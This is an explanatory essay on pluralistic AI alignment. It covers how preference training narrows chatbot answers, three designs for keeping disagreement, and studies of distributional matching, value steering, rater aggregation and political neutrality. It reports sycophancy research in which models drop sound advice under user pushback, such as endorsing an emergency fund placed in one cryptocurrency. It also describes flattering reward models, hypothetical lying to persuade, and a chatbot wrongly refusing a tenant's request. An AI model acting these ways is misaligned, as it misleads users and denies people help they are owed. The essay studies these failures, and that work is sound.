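Recruiting more poor students would help if most raters are rich students, as in the Pell Grant example, but even representative raters are not enough if the answers they see are too similar. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that mentions their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers raters four secular answers, the ratings cannot show that anyone wanted a religious one. On average, only 15% of the models' sets of four answers included one with traditional values. The researchers also tested PRISM, a dataset with demographically balanced raters and answers from 21 models, and found that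 standard training methods did poorly at learning traditional or security-minded preferences from it.

The example with A, B and C includes everyone's views and has no missing answers, yet pooling still puts B first. Another voting rule might choose A, but the chatbot would then favour A just as consistently, so its answers may be no more varied.

Sharpening happens after the reward model is finished, when training raises the chatbot's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the size of the penalty, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer the secular answer about loss and 40% the religious one, and the starting model gives each half the time. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by 0.41. With λ = 1, the tuned model gives the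 secular answer 60% of the time, which matches public opinion. With λ = 0.1, it gives that answer 98% of the time, so training has turned a modest majority into near-unanimity even though nothing is wrong with the raters or the reward model. As the penalty approaches zero, the chatbot gives only the top-scoring answer.

Neither of the 2025 studies shows how much each cause contributes, because both mainly compared finished models. Jiang and colleagues also mention causes outside the ratings, such as similar pretraining data and models learning from text that other models wrote. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train the same starting model several times, changing only the raters, the voting rule or the penalty each time.

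There is good evidence that the models can still produce the missing answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, averaged across the models, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made answers more varied. Developers can use such prompts when collecting ratings, but a grieving user who asks for comfort will probably see only the default answer.

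## Methods that keep disagreement in the model

Since a chatbot's default answer can be narrower than the range of answers it could give, some researchers want to keep people's disagreements in the finished system, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three designs for it: Overton, steerable and distributional.

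### One question, three designs

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father can no longer live alone, and asks whether she should take him in or find him a care home. In her country, 60% of people would tell her to take him in, 38% would recommend a care home, and 2% would tell her to leave him to cope.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They also let developers exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety. The woman would read the case for taking her father in and the case for a care home, but probably no case for leaving him to cope alone.

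A steerable model answers from a standpoint that someone has chosen. If the woman asked for a Confucian view, the model might stress what children owe their parents. If she asked for the view of someone who puts personal independence first, it might recommend the care home.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 100 people asked the woman's question, about 60 would get advice to take the father in, 38 to find a care home, and two to let him cope alone. This would be an odd way to give advice, but it is useful to a researcher testing a survey on simulated respondents.

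| Design | What it captures about variation across people | What it leaves out | A risk that Sorensen and colleagues mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Which reasonable views people hold | How many people hold each view | False balance, if developers define "reasonable" badly |
| Steerable | How answers differ between standpoints | Differences among people who share a standpoint | Stereotyping |
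| Distributional | How common each answer is | Who gives each answer, and why | Frequent repetition of a common but harmful opinion |

None of the three designs by itself represents different kinds of value within one person. The woman may feel a duty to her father and also want to protect her marriage. An Overton answer might mention both, but as the opinions of different people, and a steerable model might answer according to one or the other. A distributional model has the same target whether people disagree with one another or each of them wavers, as with the pooled votes on the library and the swimming pool.

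Sorensen and colleagues come closer to this kind of variation when they propose ways to test models. One is a multi-objective benchmark, which reports a separate score for each aim, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so developers can see how much of one a model gives up for the other. But a model could score well on both without keeping the two aims separate when it chooses an answer.

### Matching the spread of opinion

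Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether training can produce the distributional design. The experiment used a small language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. On one question about increasing education spending, 53.8% of Americans called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% opposed it. Jo trained the model to give each answer a probability equal to the share of the public that chose it.

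The study measures how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far along the scale, to turn the model's distribution into the public's. A perfect match scores 0. On questions not seen in training, the trained model's average distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Much of this gain may not come from learning what people think. Jo also reduced the original model's distance to 0.17 without training it, only adjusting how randomly it chose by the same amount for every question.

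Jo also trained versions of the model on one topic and tested them on others. The match improved in every combination but one, and some of the largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. This suggests that a developer might not need a survey on every question.

Open-ended questions were harder. In the American game show *Family Feud*, contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. After training on these, the model's distance from the survey answers averaged 0.67 on new questions, only about 7 points better than before. This distance uses a different scale, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The training also made the model tell jokes without their punchlines and leave about one story in three unfinished.

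Jo studied only one very small model, so larger ones may match people better or have fewer side effects. The target was the American public as a whole, so a model could match it exactly and still fail to predict how a Catholic farmer or an atheist nurse would answer.

### Steering toward several values at once

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested the steerable design on ten language models with 500 prompts and 32 values. The values came from Schwartz's theory, another psychological theory, and lists of duties and rights. The researchers told each model to answer as someone who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected a given value.

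They then had another language model judge how strongly each answer expressed the value. The judge ranked each answer among reference texts whose scores the researchers had already estimated. They used ranking rather than direct scoring because different models often disagreed about whether the same text supported or opposed a value. Ranking reduced this disagreement but did not remove it.

Some models were much easier to steer than others. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a lot whether they were told to value something or reject it, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to reject values such as benevolence. Developers may want a model to resist such an instruction, even though this makes it less steerable. Steerability also depended on the value. Most models hardly changed when told to value or reject conformity, and they shifted more when told to value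 hedonism than when told to reject it.

Kim and colleagues gave models five values at once, one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value mostly determined the answer, and the negative instructions usually weakened a value without reversing it. If models treat real people's profiles in the same way, they may miss variation within a person. For example, a man who cares most about tradition but also somewhat about pleasure and success could get answers suited to someone who cares about little except tradition.

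The scores also can't show how one person weighs two values. Kim and colleagues estimated the scores separately for each value, so someone who scores 5 for both benevolence and power may not care equally about both.

In another test, the researchers used 5% of the survey data to build value profiles for 22 American demographic groups, then had three models predict each group's most common answers. Compared with prompts that only named the group, the profiles raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The gains were uneven, with Phi-4 improving from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but falling from 60.3% to 57.2% for regions. Even perfect accuracy would show only that a model could predict the most common view in each group.

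### Keeping every rater's answer

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed how training handles disagreement among raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. Each answer had about three raters, whose scores differed in 85.3% of cases.

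The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to be less toxic. They combined the ratings in five ways and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
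| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods can make models safer.

The table supports pluralism less than the 53% suggests, because averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping every one, and an average erases disagreement. An average would also beat a single rater's opinion if raters' differences were only random errors about one true level of toxicity. The amount of data may also matter, since the last method probably discarded about 85% of the answers, while the first gave the models about three times as many ratings as there were answers. The researchers also scored every model by one standard of toxicity, so the experiment could not test whether a model served people with different standards.

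Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's. The difference between the models was 0.035, less than half the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting. Agreement within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on women's ratings would still combine the views of women who disagree with one another.

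### A reward model for each person

Personalised reward models preserve more of the disagreement between raters by giving an answer a different score for each user. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced an early version called jury learning, which modelled each annotator separately and recovered minority views that majority voting had hidden. Other researchers have trained systems to represent each user as a list of numbers and predict that user's preferences from it.

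Most users will never rate enough answers to train a model of their own, so a system can use everyone's ratings to learn how to score answers on a few qualities, then estimate only how much weight each user gives each quality. Suppose it scores replies to a grieving user for religious comfort and for practical help. Reply A gets 3 for comfort and 1 for help, and reply B gets 0 and 3. If a user gives comfort a weight of *w* and help a weight of 1 − *w*, then A is worth 2*w* + 1 and B is worth 3 − 3*w*, so B is better for that user whenever *w* is below 0.4.

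Ann has a weight of 0.8, so A is worth 2.6 to her and B is worth 0.6. Ben has a weight of 0.1, so A is worth 1.2 to him and B is worth 2.7. A pooled model with their average weight of 0.45 would choose A for both, but a personalised model would choose B for Ben. The personalised model could learn about Ben quickly, because a single choice of B suggests that his weight is below 0.4, although that choice may be a mistake.

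Personalised reward models capture variation across people better than a pooled model does, and some can represent simple trade-offs within a person. But this model still reduces everything Ben cares about to a single score, so, like any utility function, it has trouble with taboos and with options he cannot rank. A user who has not yet rated anything will get something like the average. And a model trained on what pleases Ben may learn to flatter him.

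### Equal approval for political answers

Giving every user a different answer is questionable in politics, because citizens have to decide some things together. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule called "maximum equal approval". Under this rule, the same percentage of people on each side should approve of a chatbot's answer to a controversial question, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Approving means saying that the answer fairly includes one's perspective, so people can approve of an answer that also includes views they reject.

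Suppose a developer asks supporters and opponents of gun control whether they approve of two draft answers. 85% of supporters and 45% of opponents approve of the first, while 62% of each group approve of the second. The first has the higher average, at 65%, and would win if the developer pooled everyone's ratings, but Stray's rule selects the second.

Stray also describes the rule as choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which differs slightly from requiring equal approval. If 70% of supporters and 65% of opponents approved of a third answer, strict equality would still select the one with 62% approval on each side. The other wording seems preferable because it would select the third answer, which both sides like better.

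A simpler rule would forbid chatbots to change anyone's political views. In an experiment from early 2024, conversations with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray points out that a model trained to have no such effect might hide information or lie to stop people changing their minds. He thinks whether the shift toward Biden was acceptable depends on whether good arguments or manipulation caused it.

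Maximum equal approval makes the Overton design measurable, at least for debates with clear sides, but someone still has to decide what the sides are. If 5% of people think a vaccine contains microchips, the developer must either count them as a side and risk an answer that is too generous to them, or leave them out. Stray accepts that the rule will not always give an ideal result but recommends it as a democratic default.

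### Whose values developers say they use

In her talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that developers make decisions of this kind before they collect any data. They decide what counts as a value, such as helpfulness or honesty, and which people will supply the judgments. They also decide whether to measure values by comparing answers or by stating principles, and how to resolve conflicts. In the papers she reviewed, she found these choices somewhat random and seldom justified. She warns that researchers who add a few perspectives without studying theories of pluralism or democracy may produce "pluralistic washings".

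Her criticism applies to companies as well as researchers. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reports in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. It says that they largely agreed with the Spec and that it made changes in response to disagreements. OpenAI describes collective alignment as one way for the public to help shape AI behaviour.

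General agreement with a document is limited evidence that people agree about particular cases, as Americans' support for "fairness" shows. OpenAI deliberately looked for harder cases. According to its account of a related dataset, the study's prompts came from parts of the Spec that people might reasonably see as subjective, such as upholding fairness. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, with positive numbers for things a model should do and negative numbers for things it should avoid. The size of the number recorded how much they cared, which simple comparisons miss. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so the ratings cannot show whether an unusual concern was widely shared.

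Anthropic's main document of this kind is a constitution for its language model, Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that it describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and has a crucial role in training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of its two first authors, also wrote *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Several Claude models contributed to the text, and external reviewers commented on it.

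In a summary of its constitution, Anthropic says it wants its models to be "broadly safe", which includes not undermining human oversight, and "broadly ethical", which includes honesty and acting on good values. People on both sides of the assisted suicide debate could accept that description. A commentary in Lawfare treats it as important which outsiders may help shape the constitution, and finds it unclear what the document will mean for the average person.

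OpenAI's survey lets the public object to the company's choices, and Anthropic openly states whose intentions its constitution contains. Both companies still decide what goes into their own documents.

### Preferences to rule out first

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to the starting point of pluralistic alignment and argue that many common preferences should not influence AI at all. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In some places, a model that faithfully represented local opinion would endorse beating children.

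They propose a minimum standard, or "floor", that no preference can override. A system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Without the honesty requirement, a system might lie to achieve its aim, for instance by exaggerating a drug's benefits to persuade a patient to keep taking it. Above the floor, the system can adapt its language and manners to the user and present the range of reasonable views on matters such as economic growth versus conservation.

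Sorensen and colleagues also allow developers to exclude unsafe answers, so the two sides differ mainly about which step comes first. Kazeev and Phan want developers to state the floor openly before representing anyone's values. They also doubt that a contractualist process would be enough, because people who reject the floor might negotiate standards that violate it.

Critics could object that the floor itself reflects one culture's values, and Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition. But they argue that each part can be tested against something other than public opinion: accuracy against facts, competence against results, honesty against the system's own beliefs, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably. They see no such test for views about gender roles.

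This is a good argument for accuracy, but the floor does not clearly exclude the views that Kazeev and Phan use to justify it. By their own account, parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. A system there could report the evidence of harm accurately, break no law, and still help a parent who wanted an obedient child and considered the harm acceptable. To rule this out, a developer would need to add a principle, such as a child's right not to suffer violence. Many people would support that principle, but it is a substantive value that can't be tested externally any more than a view about gender roles can.

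### Disagreement that disappears in conversation

A model can represent many views across its answers and still abandon them when a user objects. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users favour taking in an elderly father, 40% favour a care home, and the chatbot agrees with each of them. Its answers will match the spread of opinion exactly, but no user will hear a reason to reconsider.

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) tested how models respond to pressure. In each conversation, a user made a contested claim while asking for advice, then insisted on a stronger version of the claim without giving a new reason. In one example, the user wants to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user calls the model too cautious, and the model then says the plan makes sense.

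Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position in 73.2% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of 100. Three annotators judged each change and found a good reason for 18.4% of Claude's and 11.2% of GPT-4o's. The models kept their positions more often on checkable facts than on personal or professional matters.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative. Its samples are small, and both models are out of date. The annotators had to record a change as giving in whenever its basis was unclear, which probably inflates the figure for giving in, although the researchers describe it as a lower bound. The users' second messages contained no new argument, so the models had little basis for a principled change. In a third of the prompts, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving toward the user may have been right.

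A developer could still use the method to improve the other tests. After checking that a model presents several reasonable views, an evaluator could object to one of them and see whether the model keeps mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose the method as an addition to the three designs and acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as a good reason to change one's mind. For example, one annotator might accept a user's personal experience, while another might want published evidence.

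### Aligned for some people and not for others

LaCroix raises a different difficulty by comparing alignment to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another to act for it. AI systems usually have many principals. Some build, sell or use the system, and others are only affected by it. A system that is well aligned for one principal may therefore be badly aligned for another.

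A letting agency might use a steerable chatbot to handle tenants' repair requests and steer it toward keeping costs down. The chatbot may follow the agency's values perfectly while tenants wait months for heating. A chatbot that listed both sides' views in every reply would be more balanced, but the tenants would still have no heating.

LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a greater variety of people. He contrasts chatbots with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which had a narrow task and faced few conflicting demands from people. He also thinks that there are no specific preferences all humans share, so "human values" has to mean abstractions such as justice. This goes a little too far, since hardly anyone wants poisoned drinking water. Even if alignment is always relative to someone, one system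 can be better than another for everybody, as when a new chatbot costs the agency less and gets the heating repaired sooner.

When no such improvements remain, somebody has to decide between the agency and the tenants. LaCroix wants institutions that let affected people challenge how others set a system's objectives and judge its performance. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a tenant's request, the tenant needs someone with the authority to overrule it, and none of the three designs includes such a person.
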